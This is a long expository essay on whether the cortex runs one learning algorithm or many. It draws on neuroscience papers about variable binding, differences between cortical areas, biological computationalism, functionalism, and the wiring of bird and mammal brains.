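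Marcus and colleagues describe four ways in which neurons might bind a role, such as "subject", to its filler, such as "dog". In the first, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex acts as an address, which the basal ganglia use to choose another part to store or release information, whatever that part contains. The second gives each variable its own patch of cortex, like a register in a computer, and copies symbols between patches by switching connections on and off. The third represents "subject" and "dog" as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and multiplies them to form a new vector. The same connections could then bind "subject" to "cat". In the fourth, cells for a role and its filler fire together at one moment in a rhythmic cycle, and other pairs fire at other moments.

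These mechanisms differ substantially, and several need precise wiring or gates that a simple pattern recogniser would lack. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit machinery for binding. An experiment in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) weakens the case that binding needs a dedicated circuit. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer with 12 layers of the same design and no built-in binding operation. It had to read 17-line programs, with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and give the value of a variable such as z by following up to four links and ignoring irrelevant lines.

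For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% with a shortcut, guessing the number on the first or second line. Much later its accuracy jumped again, eventually to more than 99.9% on new programs. To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program and on a copy with a different starting number, then transplanted parts of its internal activity from the second run into the first. Transplants at successive links of the chain changed the answer, which showed that the network was passing the number along the chain. It still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line.

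So a uniform architecture can learn to bind variables. But the transformer relied heavily on attention, a built-in operation that lets each position in the text fetch information from earlier positions. Attention is a flexible form of routing, which is also on the list. The experiment suggests that binding need not be a separate primitive in a system that already routes information well. No one yet knows whether an ordinary patch of cortex can route information that flexibly.

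### Byrnes's attempt to cover all ten

In 2020 Steven Byrnes tried to explain every entry on the list with one algorithm. In his scheme, the cortex builds a huge number of small generative models. Each model predicts whether certain other models, or certain inputs from outside the cortex, will be active, and assigns a confidence to each prediction. Models that don't contradict each other can combine, so models for "purple" and "jar" can form "purple jar". The cortex searches for the combination that best accounts for its input and suits its goals.

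Several entries follow naturally. Perception is the search for models that fit the input, which includes knowledge from outside the senses, so a reader sees a smudged letter as the one that completes the word. Sequencing needs no extra machinery because predictions can be about later moments. Working memory is a model that fades gradually after use. Active models route information because each sends its predictions to particular targets. For decisions, models with conflicting predictions suppress one another, and the basal ganglia boost whichever is most likely to bring reward. Byrnes simply assumed that gain control was part of the common algorithm.

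Byrnes illustrated variable binding with the sentence "You jump". A model for "you" predicts a noun, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third predicts a sentence in which a noun comes before a verb, so the three fit together. This example is too easy because it has only one noun, which must be the subject. Byrnes did not explain how the scheme would track which animal chases and which runs away when a dog chases a cat, and admitted not having thought deeply about binding.

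Byrnes later warned that the post dates from an early stage of learning neuroscience and contains unspecified mistakes and confusions. The post is best read as a sketch of how one algorithm might produce varied abilities. The vaguer the description of a "generative model", the more easily it covers all ten abilities, and only a working program could show that the same procedure produces them all.

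### One way of learning, many things to learn

Marblestone moved towards a middle position. *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016) separates three claims that people often merge. Cortical areas might run a common computation, processing signals in the same way from moment to moment. They might share only a learning rule and end up computing different things. Or they might share only a communication interface, exchanging signals in a common format while working differently inside. Marblestone found the common interface most plausible and the common computation least plausible. Marblestone would consider even 20 or 30 basic processes across the whole brain a small number, because researchers could hope to understand them all and use them in AI.

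Later that year, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) developed the idea of a shared learning rule in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. They suggest that much of the brain learns by reducing cost functions, another name for loss functions, and that these differ between areas and change as a child grows. One area might learn to reduce errors in movement while another learns to predict what the eyes will see. For this to work, neurons need some way to work out how each connection, even one several layers back, contributed to an error. Artificial networks do this with an algorithm called backpropagation, and Marblestone and colleagues argue that real neurons could approximate it.

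They use faces as an example. A simple innate circuit could detect two dark dots above a line, which is roughly what a face looks like to a newborn. It would recognise faces poorly, but it could pick out likely faces for a general learning system to study. Signals from social rewards could later train that system to distinguish expressions. Evolution would have to specify only the crude detector and the order in which the system learns things, which may take much less genetic information than specifying the finished skill.

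This resolves much of the dispute. Most of the ten entries describe what circuits do after learning, and someone who believes in a common learning rule can accept that those computations differ. Byrnes allows loss functions to vary between areas. But Marblestone and colleagues also think learning works within specialised structures, such as circuits suited to short-term memory or to routing. The two sides still disagree about how much of that structure the cortex has before it learns, and whether every area changes its connections by the same rule.

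Under this compromise, a program that copied the learning rule would also need the right cost functions in the right order, or some substitute for them. If Byrnes is right, many of those cost functions originate in the untidy circuits of the brainstem and hypothalamus.

### How much areas of one cortex differ

Marcus and colleagues collected evidence that cortical areas differ in their local circuits as well as thickness. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small knobs that receive most excitatory input, as those in primary visual areas. Cells containing the protein parvalbumin make up about three quarters of the inhibitory cells in the primary visual cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, the largest class, at about 45%, contains calretinin instead. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal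 cortex strengthen, which may help keep a memory active.

Newer methods can map such differences across the whole cortex. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024) measured the activity of 104 genes in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse hemispheres, including about 4.2 million cortical neurons. The mixture of cell types in a patch of cortex strongly predicted which area it belonged to, and areas with similar mixtures tended to be strongly connected. *A Comprehensive Atlas of Cell Type Density Patterns* (2025) sorted cortical areas by the densities of 24 cell types and found four main clusters. The areas for touch, sight and hearing fell into one cluster, and frontal and medial association areas fell into another. The similarity of the sensory areas supports the objection that the ferret experiments swapped inputs between areas that were already alike.

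Some of the variation comes from input. When the researchers removed both eyes from newborn mice, the mixture of cell types in the visual areas shifted. But input from the eyes cannot explain all of it. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) covers more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the human fetal cortex at seven ages. Most areas blended gradually into the next, but an abrupt boundary between the primary and secondary visual cortex had appeared by the 20th week of pregnancy, long before the fetus could see.

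The gradual changes fit Byrnes's argument that the cortex consists of variations on one design, but the abrupt boundary is an exception. It is an odd one, because the two areas are adjacent and both process vision, so a sharp difference in cell types may not mean a sharp difference in procedure. Or Dean and his earlier co-authors may have been right to hesitate before extending the single algorithm even to secondary sensory areas.

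Wiring data would be better evidence than cell types, but there is much less of it. In 2016 Marblestone could not point to any detailed wiring map that compared cortical areas. Granier and colleagues list three large reconstructions since then: the mouse whisker column, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that spans several areas, and a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. None is from the prefrontal cortex, where Marcus and colleagues expect to find the circuits for binding and gating.

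### A setting or another algorithm

Such differences are hyperparameters, as Byrnes suggests, if they leave the procedure itself unchanged. The size of their effect is a poor guide to this. In the normalisation example, changing one exponent turned gain control into selection without adding a term to the formula. Conversely, a small change in which signals a connection responds to could produce a new learning rule while barely changing the cell counts.

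Anatomical scans could easily miss such a change. *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior* (2026) finds two gradients across the human visual cortex, measurable in brain scans of its thickness and its myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Both gradients track the layout of visual functions, but they relate differently to visual behaviour and change differently over a lifetime. They may well reflect settings, but the scans cannot show whether the underlying circuits follow the same rule.

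For a direct test, researchers would build a model of one area and specify in advance which of its numbers may vary between areas. The list would have to be short, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. They would fit the model to the first area, then change only those numbers to predict how neurons in a second area respond and how their connections change with practice. If the predictions were accurate, the two areas would be running the same algorithm with different settings. If the model worked only with a new rule, such as one that lets connections change only when basal ganglia activity permits it, the second area would be running a different algorithm.

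Dehghani's work suggests a more formal way to compare circuits, based on everything they can do. The method divides a circuit's activity into a few states, records how each input changes each state, and calculates the effect of every possible sequence of inputs. One simple model has two competing groups of excitatory cells and a shared inhibitory pool, giving eight states and four inputs. Under any constant input, the model eventually stops changing. But sequences of inputs can transform its states in 326 distinct ways, 49 of which contain cycles. In the simplest cycle, one group remains the winner while the inhibitory pool switches on and off.

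Two areas with the same repertoire of transformations would be equivalent in a precise sense, whatever cells they used. But the repertoire depends on how researchers divide the activity into states. Dehghani's three-state model of normalisation has 13 possible transformations, and one of its basic inputs produces a cycle on its own. The four-state model has 24 transformations, and cycles appear only when inputs are combined. Researchers could therefore make one operation look like two by dividing its activity more finely, so they would have to agree on the states before comparing, say, visual with prefrontal cortex.

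## The view that brain computation cannot be separated from living tissue

Jaan Aru, a neuroscientist at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and a colleague, Borjan Milinkovic, accept that brains compute but think this computation does not divide into a program and the hardware that runs it. Aru therefore doubts that a programmer could write down whatever the cortex runs, an assumption shared by those who think it runs one algorithm and those who think it runs many. If he and Milinkovic are right, the argument from brains to general AI fails because nobody could turn the brain's procedure into software.

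*A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026) outlines Milinkovic and Aru's theory of biological computationalism. Brains combine discrete events, such as a neuron's spikes, with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other. Changes at one scale also affect other scales. A change in a cell's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, can alter the activity of a whole circuit, which then alters the cell. Milinkovic and Aru think that brains evolved this tight coupling because it saves energy, and that limits on energy also shape how brains learn and what they can represent.

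Their slogan is that "the algorithm is the substrate". Aru was more cautious in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 231 Jaan Aru* (2026), and said this was true "partly, at least". Aru finds Marr's levels useful in many contexts, but thinks the brain's molecules and electric fields limit which procedures it can run, and that the procedures fit those limits too closely to be separated from them. Aru compared this to the copying of DNA. Anyone can write down the rule that pairs each letter with its complement, but the written rule won't build a cell, where the pairing comes from how the molecules fit together. This comparison supports Aru's view less than it seems to, because a program that applies the pairing rule does produce the right sequence, and someone who wanted only the sequence wouldn't need the cell.

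### Chemistry inside and between cells

Anaesthesia provides better evidence that such details matter. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) describes large pyramidal cells in layer 5 that have two compartments. One receives information from the outside world, and the other receives signals generated by the brain itself, such as predictions from other areas. In this theory, the compartments interact while an animal is conscious, so feedback can change the cell's output. Anaesthetics uncouple them. The wiring stays intact and the cells can still fire, but feedback no longer affects their output. The coupling depends on metabotropic receptors, which modellers usually leave out of artificial neural networks. A program based only on a wiring diagram would also omit this mechanism.

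Wiring diagrams leave out other chemical signals too. Neuromodulators spread widely through the brain and adjust its activity over seconds to minutes. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, molecules from different branches of one neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Astroglia, cells that surround and support neurons, may also matter. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) mentions them among the features that researchers have proposed as necessary for conscious processing in the brain.

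Aru also points to changing ideas about memory. Neuroscientists long thought that the brain held information in working memory by keeping certain neurons spiking. They now think it can also hold information without this spiking, and those who study longer-lasting memories increasingly look for molecular changes. Aru suspects that spikes get so much attention partly because researchers learned to record them early.

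The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives two further examples in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it at an impractical number of places. Chintaluri and Vogels found that some spikes help a neuron avoid a build-up of damaging chemicals, so firing partly serves to keep the neuron alive.

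Both examples are good reasons to doubt that anyone could replace the neurons of a living brain with silicon one at a time, since each artificial cell would have to handle its neighbours' chemistry. They are weaker objections to a program, which would have no living neighbours. It would need to reproduce only the useful effect of nitric oxide, perhaps with one number for each small volume of tissue. It could perhaps also omit the protective spikes, although other neurons receive them too and the circuit may have come to depend on them.

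### Whether a computer could calculate what a brain does

Critics who think the material matters make three different claims. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computer could calculate everything a brain does. Aru's work suggests that a computer might simulate a brain, but perhaps only by reproducing so much detail that there would be no simpler algorithm to extract. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could reproduce a person's behaviour without having a mind.

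Penrose relies on Gödel's theorem. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough to cover basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules cannot prove. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concludes that their understanding can't come from following rules. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose suggests that the process behind this understanding involves quantum measurement, and that explaining it will require a physical theory not yet found.

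This would rule out copying the brain's algorithm, but the argument has a serious gap. A mathematician can be sure that the unprovable statement is true only if they are sure that the rules are consistent. Nobody has that assurance about the rules of their own brain, because people make mistakes and cannot inspect all the rules they follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that some critics also doubt the argument would support Penrose's claims about consciousness and physics even if it worked.

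A milder worry is that digital computers can only approximate continuous quantities. In a chaotic system, even a tiny rounding error grows until the simulation and the original behave differently. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that a weather model also soon departs from the actual weather, but it can still reproduce how hurricanes form, how big they get and how fast they move. An emulation meant to predict one person's next thought might fail for this reason, but rounding error is much less of a problem for someone copying only the learning procedure.

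### Simulation with no simpler algorithm

Aru's claim is harder to dismiss, because evolution may never have produced a clean division between software and hardware. Engineers maintain that division so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Seth describes an experiment that shows what can happen without it. Adrian Thompson used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary designs and keep the best, to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their parts lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson put chips in fridges to try to overcome this.

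Nobody could have copied such a circuit to another chip and relied on it to work. But an engineer who knew what the circuit was for could have designed a portable one to do the same job. Byrnes made the same argument about the crustacean ganglion, where the engineer would also need to know what the circuit is for.

Seth bases another argument on energy use. Keeping software independent of hardware takes a lot of energy, because a computer must constantly correct errors to keep each 1 a 1. Geoffrey Hinton calls this immortal computation, since the program outlasts any particular machine. Mortal computation saves energy by exploiting the quirks of one piece of hardware, and the program is lost when that hardware fails. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Seth thinks that if it computes at all, its computations are probably mortal.

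This view seems more plausible for what a brain has learned than for how it learns. Connection strengths that suit one person's neurons might well be useless in another's, which is a problem for emulation. But the learning procedure has to work in every newborn, and no two have identical tissue, so it must tolerate much physical variation. It could still depend on something all living neurons share, and the energy argument doesn't exclude this.

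Some of the missing detail may also be fairly easy to put into software. Quanta Magazine reports that a deep network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. A faithful copy of the cortex would therefore need far more computation than the number of neurons suggests, but the result also implies that ordinary software can approximate what a neuron does. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who leads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, thinks programmers can replace molecules with algorithmic equivalents. In preliminary work, his team gave artificial neurons a feature of biological ones, different firing rates, and found that they learned better as a group.

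Researchers may eventually be able to measure how much detail they can leave out. Seth describes tests of *informational closure*, which check whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. Suppose a model predicts a circuit's future activity from its firing rates. If adding the state of every ion channel doesn't improve the predictions, a programmer can ignore the channels. If it improves them a lot, firing rates alone are not enough, but adding one other variable, such as the local level of a neuromodulator, might provide most of the same improvement. The strong version of Aru's view would be right only if no manageable set of variables were enough. Nobody has shown this, and Aru says that scientists do not yet understand the computations that run across scales and need new mathematics to study them.

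### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle's objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) would hold even if the software worked perfectly. Searle imagined a person in a room who cannot read Chinese but follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols, and so gives answers as good as a native speaker's. The person runs the program and still understands no Chinese. Searle extended the example to brain simulation by replacing the symbols with water pipes, whose valves open and close in the same pattern as a Chinese speaker's synapses. Searle thought the pipes wouldn't understand Chinese either. He concluded that an artificial mind would need to duplicate the brain's causal powers, which no program can do by itself, but he allowed that some material other than neurons might have the same powers.

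Whether a system is intelligent and whether it has experiences are separate questions. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, such as achieving goals in many environments, and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. A program that simulates a chess player produces real chess moves, even though a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Searle could therefore be right about understanding and experience without that limiting what a program can achieve.

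Some views link consciousness and ability. Penrose thinks mathematical understanding depends on consciousness, so a computer that lacked consciousness would also lack an ability. Many functionalists think a program with the right organisation would have experiences as well as abilities. Seth thinks consciousness and ability are distinct in principle but may depend on each other in practice. Regret, for instance, probably requires the ability to compare what happened with what would have happened after a different choice. Seth also allows that some forms of intelligence might need living tissue.

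Aru calls intelligence and consciousness "clearly not the same thing", and much of Aru's evidence, including the work on anaesthesia, is about consciousness. Milinkovic and Aru suggest that "mind-like cognition" may need the brain's kind of computation, but they accept that digital systems can become more capable. Their theory is therefore a weaker objection to general AI than their slogan implies.

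### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour results, so any material that can support this pattern of causes will do. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of adding whole numbers, which brains do with biological machinery and calculators do without it. A reader's comment under *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* uses this point against the rainstorm comparison, arguing that a simulated calculator really adds even though a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Planning and problem-solving seem more like addition than like rain, because we want an answer from them, but it is much less clear whether pain is like addition.

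A thought experiment extends the reply to experience. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd to suppose that their experience fades. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument is circular. If experience does depend on the material, it would change during the surgery, and the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects on practical grounds that silicon parts would not behave exactly like neurons, because metabolism, electric fields and precise timing all influence neural activity.

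Klatzmann and Doerig divide these objections by whether they claim that living tissue can process information in ways that machines can't. If living tissue has no such ability, a patient with a digital implant would report the same experiences as before, and no experiment could reveal that the experiences had gone. AI builders could also still reproduce everything needed for intelligence. If living tissue does have special abilities, defenders of the objection must identify the feature responsible, show that machines cannot have it, and show that it matters. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has done all of this for consciousness. For example, experiments have linked the two-compartment cells to consciousness but have not shown that a machine couldn't combine two streams of input in the same way.

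*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) proposes another difference, that neurons use up and rebuild their own material as they compute. A functionalist might take this as support for functionalism, because if the computation continues while the molecules are replaced, it can't depend on those particular molecules. It may still depend on having replacements of the same kind.

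Milinkovic and Aru are closer to functionalism than they first appear. They say they are not making a "biology or nothing" argument and would accept a new material if it had the right continuous dynamics, coupling between scales and energy limits. They disagree with most functionalists mainly about how detailed the causal pattern has to be.

### What birds can show about the material

Birds show that the pattern does not need six layers. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers are mainly useful for the senses. Input from the eye arrives as a two-dimensional map, and the circuits that analyse each point for edges, brightness and colour can sit in stacked sheets. The NCL lacks this arrangement, but its large-scale connections are similar to those of the prefrontal cortex. Both areas are hubs with dense links to many specialised areas, and a program could copy that kind of organisation.

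Comparing bird and mammal brains provides no direct evidence about whether silicon could perform the same computation. To test whether living neurons are necessary, researchers need cases without them, but birds and mammals both have them. In both crows and apes, these cells spike, respond to neuromodulators and use energy to maintain themselves. Seth distinguishes between performing a function in different ways within one material and performing it in different materials. Birds and mammals are at most an example of the first, so evidence about silicon has to come from machines, including simulations of brain tissue.

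Birds are more useful for testing claims about particular biological parts. Aru and colleagues link consciousness in mammals to the two-compartment cells of layer 5. The NCL has no layer 5, but its neurons track whether a crow reports seeing a faint stimulus. If crows are conscious, either their neurons combine the two kinds of input in some other way, or consciousness doesn't require combining them. Experimenters could look for a similar coupling in the NCL and check whether anaesthetics disrupt it.

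## How far bird and mammal circuits are wired alike

Anatomists used to compare most of a bird's forebrain with the basal ganglia of mammals, which they associated with stereotyped, instinctive behaviour. The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten helped overturn this comparison in the 1960s by tracing the inputs to cell clusters in the pigeon forebrain.

Karten chose pigeons partly because B. F. Skinner and other psychologists had already studied their behaviour thoroughly, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2025). He used the Nauta-Gygax technique, which meant damaging a small group of cells and then staining their dying fibres to see where they led. The damage had to be in exactly the right place, so Karten and his colleague Bill Hodos built a holder to keep the bird's head steady and made an atlas of the pigeon brain.

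### Matching clusters to layers

The pathways that Karten found resembled those of the mammalian cortex. In a pigeon, signals from the ears pass through the thalamus to Field L, a part of the DVR, much as a mammal's pass through the thalamus to layer 4 of the auditory cortex. Karten proposed that the cells in each cluster correspond to the cells in a particular cortical layer, an idea that *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* calls the "equivalent cell hypothesis". On this view, several clusters together make up the circuit that a mammal fits into one column, so it is a mistake to compare a single cluster with a whole cortical area.

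Karten also made the separate claim that birds and mammals had inherited these cells from a common ancestor. His proposal covered only part of the DVR. Butler, Reiner and Karten (2011), in *Evolution of the amniote pallium and the origins of mammalian neocortex*, match many of the DVR's cell groups to layers of the auditory and visual cortex, but others to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion.

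If clusters correspond to layers, neighbouring clusters should connect point to point, as layers do within a column. Wang, Brzozowska-Prechtl and Karten (2010), in *Laminar and columnar auditory cortex in avian brain*, looked for such connections in brain slices from chicks less than five days old. They injected a tracer, a substance that cells transport along their fibres, into spots at most about 0.2 millimetres wide. Whichever region they injected, the labelled cells and fibres formed a narrow column that crossed all the regions at right angles. Earlier researchers had found that cells preferring the same pitch line up across Field L, but this could have happened only because the input from the thalamus arrives sorted by pitch. The tracer showed that the regions also connect to one another along these lines.

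Wang and colleagues could then suggest a counterpart for each layer. Guy and Staiger (2017), in *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*, point to genes that are active in both members of some of these pairs.

| Cortical layer | Proposed counterpart in a bird's auditory pallium | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Field L2 | Input from the auditory thalamus; densely packed, very small cells; activity of the gene RORB |
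| Layers 2 and 3 | Field L1 and the caudal mesopallium | Input from the region above in this table; connections back to it and on to other auditory regions |
| Layers 5 and 6 | Part of the arcopallium, with Field L3 and the dorsal nidopallium | Output to the thalamus and midbrain; activity of the gene ER81 in layer 5 and the arcopallium |

The match is weakest for layers 5 and 6. In a mammal, the cells that send signals out of the cortex are in the same column as the cells that receive input, whereas in a chick they are some distance from Field L, in a part of the arcopallium that has neither layers nor columns. Wang and colleagues also found no pyramidal cells with a long branch reaching up through several layers. Many cortical pyramidal cells have one, including the two-compartment cells that Aru and colleagues link to consciousness. If the cortical algorithm depends on a single cell combining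 signals from different layers, a bird must either combine them in some other way or run a different algorithm.

### Recordings from finches listening to song

Anatomy shows where signals can go, but not what cells do with them. For *Coding principles of the canonical cortical microcircuit in the avian brain*, Calabrese and Woolley (2015) therefore recorded from neurons across the auditory pallium of zebra finches. According to Medical Xpress' *Study finds mammalian and avian brains share corticosensory microcircuit* (2015), six awake males with their heads held still heard ten samples of finch song, each played 30 to 40 times in a shuffled order.

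The neurons fell into two classes, as they do in the neocortex. Some produced wide electrical spikes at low rates, like the neocortex's excitatory principal cells. Others produced narrow spikes at higher rates, like its inhibitory cells. The wide-spiking cells also responded more selectively to sounds.

Responses differed between regions as the cortical comparison predicts. Field L2 responded first, followed by L3, then L1 and the caudal mesopallium, and finally the secondary auditory areas. The researchers also compared how many cells stayed silent during a song, how many songs left a given cell silent, and how simply a cell's response depended on the frequency and timing of the sound. These measures differed between regions, between cell classes and with distance much as they do in the neocortex.

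The finding that field L2 responds first adds little to the anatomy, because L2 gets its input straight from the thalamus and would probably respond first whatever algorithm it ran. The selectivity results are more informative because the wiring does not guarantee them. But several different procedures can make cells selective, as Saxe and colleagues' comparison of learning algorithms suggests. The recordings therefore make it more plausible that hearing works similarly in finches and mammals, but they do not identify any procedure the two share.

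The two classes of cell also match only coarsely between birds and mammals. Spike width is only indirect evidence of what a cell does, although *Parsing social context in auditory forebrain of male zebra finches* notes that researchers have since confirmed the classes with molecular methods in one secondary auditory area. About half the neurons in that area are inhibitory, according to tissue studies cited in *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals*, whereas inhibitory cells are a minority in the neocortex. The mammalian circuit also depends on subtypes of inhibitory cell, such as the VIP cells that release pyramidal cells from inhibition, and spike width alone can't show whether finches have an equivalent. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* states that these circuits in birds consist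 of classes of neuron with no counterpart in the neocortex, which would mean that birds and mammals have similar circuits made of different cells.

### Polarised light and tracers in pigeons and owls

The chick and finch studies both concerned hearing. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Stacho, Herold and colleagues asked whether the same arrangement exists throughout the sensory parts of the DVR and the Wulst. They first used three-dimensional polarised light imaging to map the directions of nerve fibres in three pigeons, and compared them with those in the visual cortex of a rat, a vervet monkey and a person.

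The method relies on the insulating myelin around many fibres, which affects polarised light differently depending on the angle of the fibre. The researchers cut the brain into slices 0.06 millimetres thick, shone light through each slice and took a series of pictures while rotating a polarising filter. The brightness I of each pixel rises and falls with the angle r of the filter:

I(r) = (T/2) × [1 + R × sin(2r − 2φ)]

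Here T measures how much light the tissue lets through on average. The angle φ is the direction of the fibres within the slice, which the researchers can read from the filter angles at which the pixel is brightest. R is the strength of the variation, and depends on how steeply the fibres tilt out of the slice:

R = sin[2π × (d/λ) × b × cos²α]

In this formula, d is the thickness of the slice, λ is the wavelength of the light, b is the strength of the myelin's optical effect, and α is the angle of tilt. Fibres lying flat in the slice have a tilt of zero, so cos²α is 1 and the brightness varies strongly. At a tilt of 60 degrees, cos²α is 0.25, and at 90 degrees it is zero and the brightness stops varying. Together, φ and α give the fibres' direction in three dimensions. The method works less well where many fibres cross within one pixel, because their signals can cancel.

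In the sensory DVR and the Wulst, most fibres ran either along the boundaries between regions or at right angles to them, forming a grid like the one in the mammalian cortex. This kind of image cannot show where a fibre starts or ends, or which way it carries signals, so Stacho and colleagues used tracers in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related.

To trace local connections, the researchers placed crystals of one tracer on brain slices kept alive for several hours. Cells took up the tracer and carried it both towards and away from their cell bodies. To trace longer connections, the researchers injected a second tracer into living pigeons. Fibre endings absorbed it and carried it back to their cell bodies, which showed which regions send fibres to the injected area.

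In the DVR, the circuits for vision, hearing and touch on the beak were much the same, and the Wulst had a similar circuit. A region that receives sensory input sends parallel bundles of fibres up to the mesopallium, which sends fibres back down to the same place. The bundles pass through an intermediate region that also connects to both the input region and the mesopallium. Some cells in this region send fibres sideways to neighbouring columns, to the NCL (the bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex) or to the motor areas of the arcopallium. Fibres from the input region appear to make contact with these cells, so sensory signals have a short route to the NCL.

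Pigeons and owls differed mainly in the Wulst, where an owl's input layer is thicker and has two bands. This fits how owls use the Wulst, which is to judge depth by comparing the views from their two forward-facing eyes. In terms of the earlier debate about the cortex, the difference looks more like a change of settings than a new design.

The researchers also list some differences from mammals. The input regions of the bird pallium receive a great deal of excitatory feedback, while layer 4 of the mammalian cortex receives only a modest amount from other layers. Unlike layer 4 cells, input cells in the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, and the sensory DVR has no direct output to the thalamus and brainstem. The difference in feedback probably matters most for an algorithm. If the rest of the column constantly influences the input region, that region is less like a relay and more like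 a place where the brain combines sensory input with what it has already worked out.

### No repeating columns in the NCL

In the part of the DVR that contains the NCL, Stacho and colleagues found a patchwork of fibres rather than the regular grid. Fibres cross at right angles in only some of the patches.

If the NCL lacks the column circuit, a crow's planning doesn't require that circuit. The NCL might run a different algorithm from the bird's sensory areas, and there would then be no single bird algorithm to compare with the cortex's. Or both might run the same algorithm on different wiring, which would mean the algorithm doesn't need the column circuit.

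A third possibility is that the NCL contains much the same circuit in a less orderly arrangement. Polarised light imaging would miss this because it detects the directions of fibres, not which cells they connect. The tracer injections into the NCL don't settle it either, as they were meant to trace its inputs from the sensory areas, not its internal wiring. The evidence for a uniform cortex has a similar gap for the prefrontal cortex.

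### Hubs and short paths in the pigeon's forebrain

At a larger scale, the NCL looks more like the prefrontal cortex. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combined more than forty years of tracing studies into a connectome, or wiring map, of the pigeon's forebrain. The map has 52 regions and 344 connections. It treats each region as a single point and records only whether one region sends fibres to another.

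The regions form five modules, groups that connect more densely within themselves than with the rest of the forebrain. One module includes the NCL and the premotor areas, and another centres on the hippocampus. The other three handle vision, hearing, and a combination of emotion and signals from the internal organs. Five regions are hubs, meaning they lie on an unusually large share of the shortest routes between other regions. They are the NCL, two premotor parts of the arcopallium, an area beside the hippocampus, and an area whose connections resemble those of the mammalian cingulate cortex. In mammals, too, the hubs include prefrontal, premotor, cingulate and hippocampal areas.

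Shanahan and colleagues also tested whether the pigeon's forebrain is a "small world", meaning that it has tight local groups but still needs few steps to get from any region to any other. They calculated

σ = (C/C₀) / (L/L₀)

where C measures how often two regions that connect to the same third region also connect to each other, and L is the average number of steps between regions along the shortest route. C₀ and L₀ are the same quantities for randomly connected networks, so a value of σ well above 1 indicates a small world.

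For the pigeon, C was 0.365 and L was 2.40. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each region's numbers of inputs and outputs, the averages were 0.251 and 2.31. This gives a σ of 1.40, between the values for the cortex of a cat (1.30) and a macaque (1.71). Against random networks that preserved only the total numbers of regions and connections, σ was just 1.04, which the researchers describe as insignificant. σ therefore depends a good deal on which random networks are used for comparison. The pigeon's short paths are also unremarkable, because the shuffled networks had slightly shorter ones.

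Such properties are common in networks that do very different things. Airline routes have hubs and short paths, and even the nematode worm *C. elegans* gathers signals in a small core of hub neurons, as Güntürkün and colleagues point out. They give more weight to which regions serve as hubs in pigeons, and this is better evidence. It suggests that birds and mammals both bring information together in areas that handle memory and the control of behaviour. But two brains could share this layout and still compute different things, because an algorithm would lie in the circuits inside each region, the strength of the connections, and how they change with learning, none of which the connectome shows.

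Drawing the map also involved some judgement. The software first divided the forebrain into two large modules containing seven smaller ones. The researchers then adjusted this division by hand to get the five modules, which scored better on their measure of modularity and made more anatomical sense. The auditory module has no clear counterpart in the human brain. Some connections missing from the map may exist but not have been found yet.

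### A mouse with disordered layers

A mutant mouse called *reeler* offers a cleaner test of the effect of layers than comparing birds with mammals, which differ in many other ways. The mouse lacks reelin, a protein that guides young neurons to their places as the cortex develops. Guy and Staiger report that the *reeler* cortex contains the usual types of cell in roughly the usual numbers, but out of order. In the area for touch, the layers disappear completely, and most types of cell can be found at any depth.

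In reeler mice, fibres from the thalamus still reach the cells that would normally be in layer 4, although they take an unusual route, climbing to the surface of the cortex before turning back down. Touching a whisker still activates the right patch of cortex, and the visual cortex still has an orderly map of what the eyes see. Developing neurons evidently don't need to be in the right layer to connect to the right cells.

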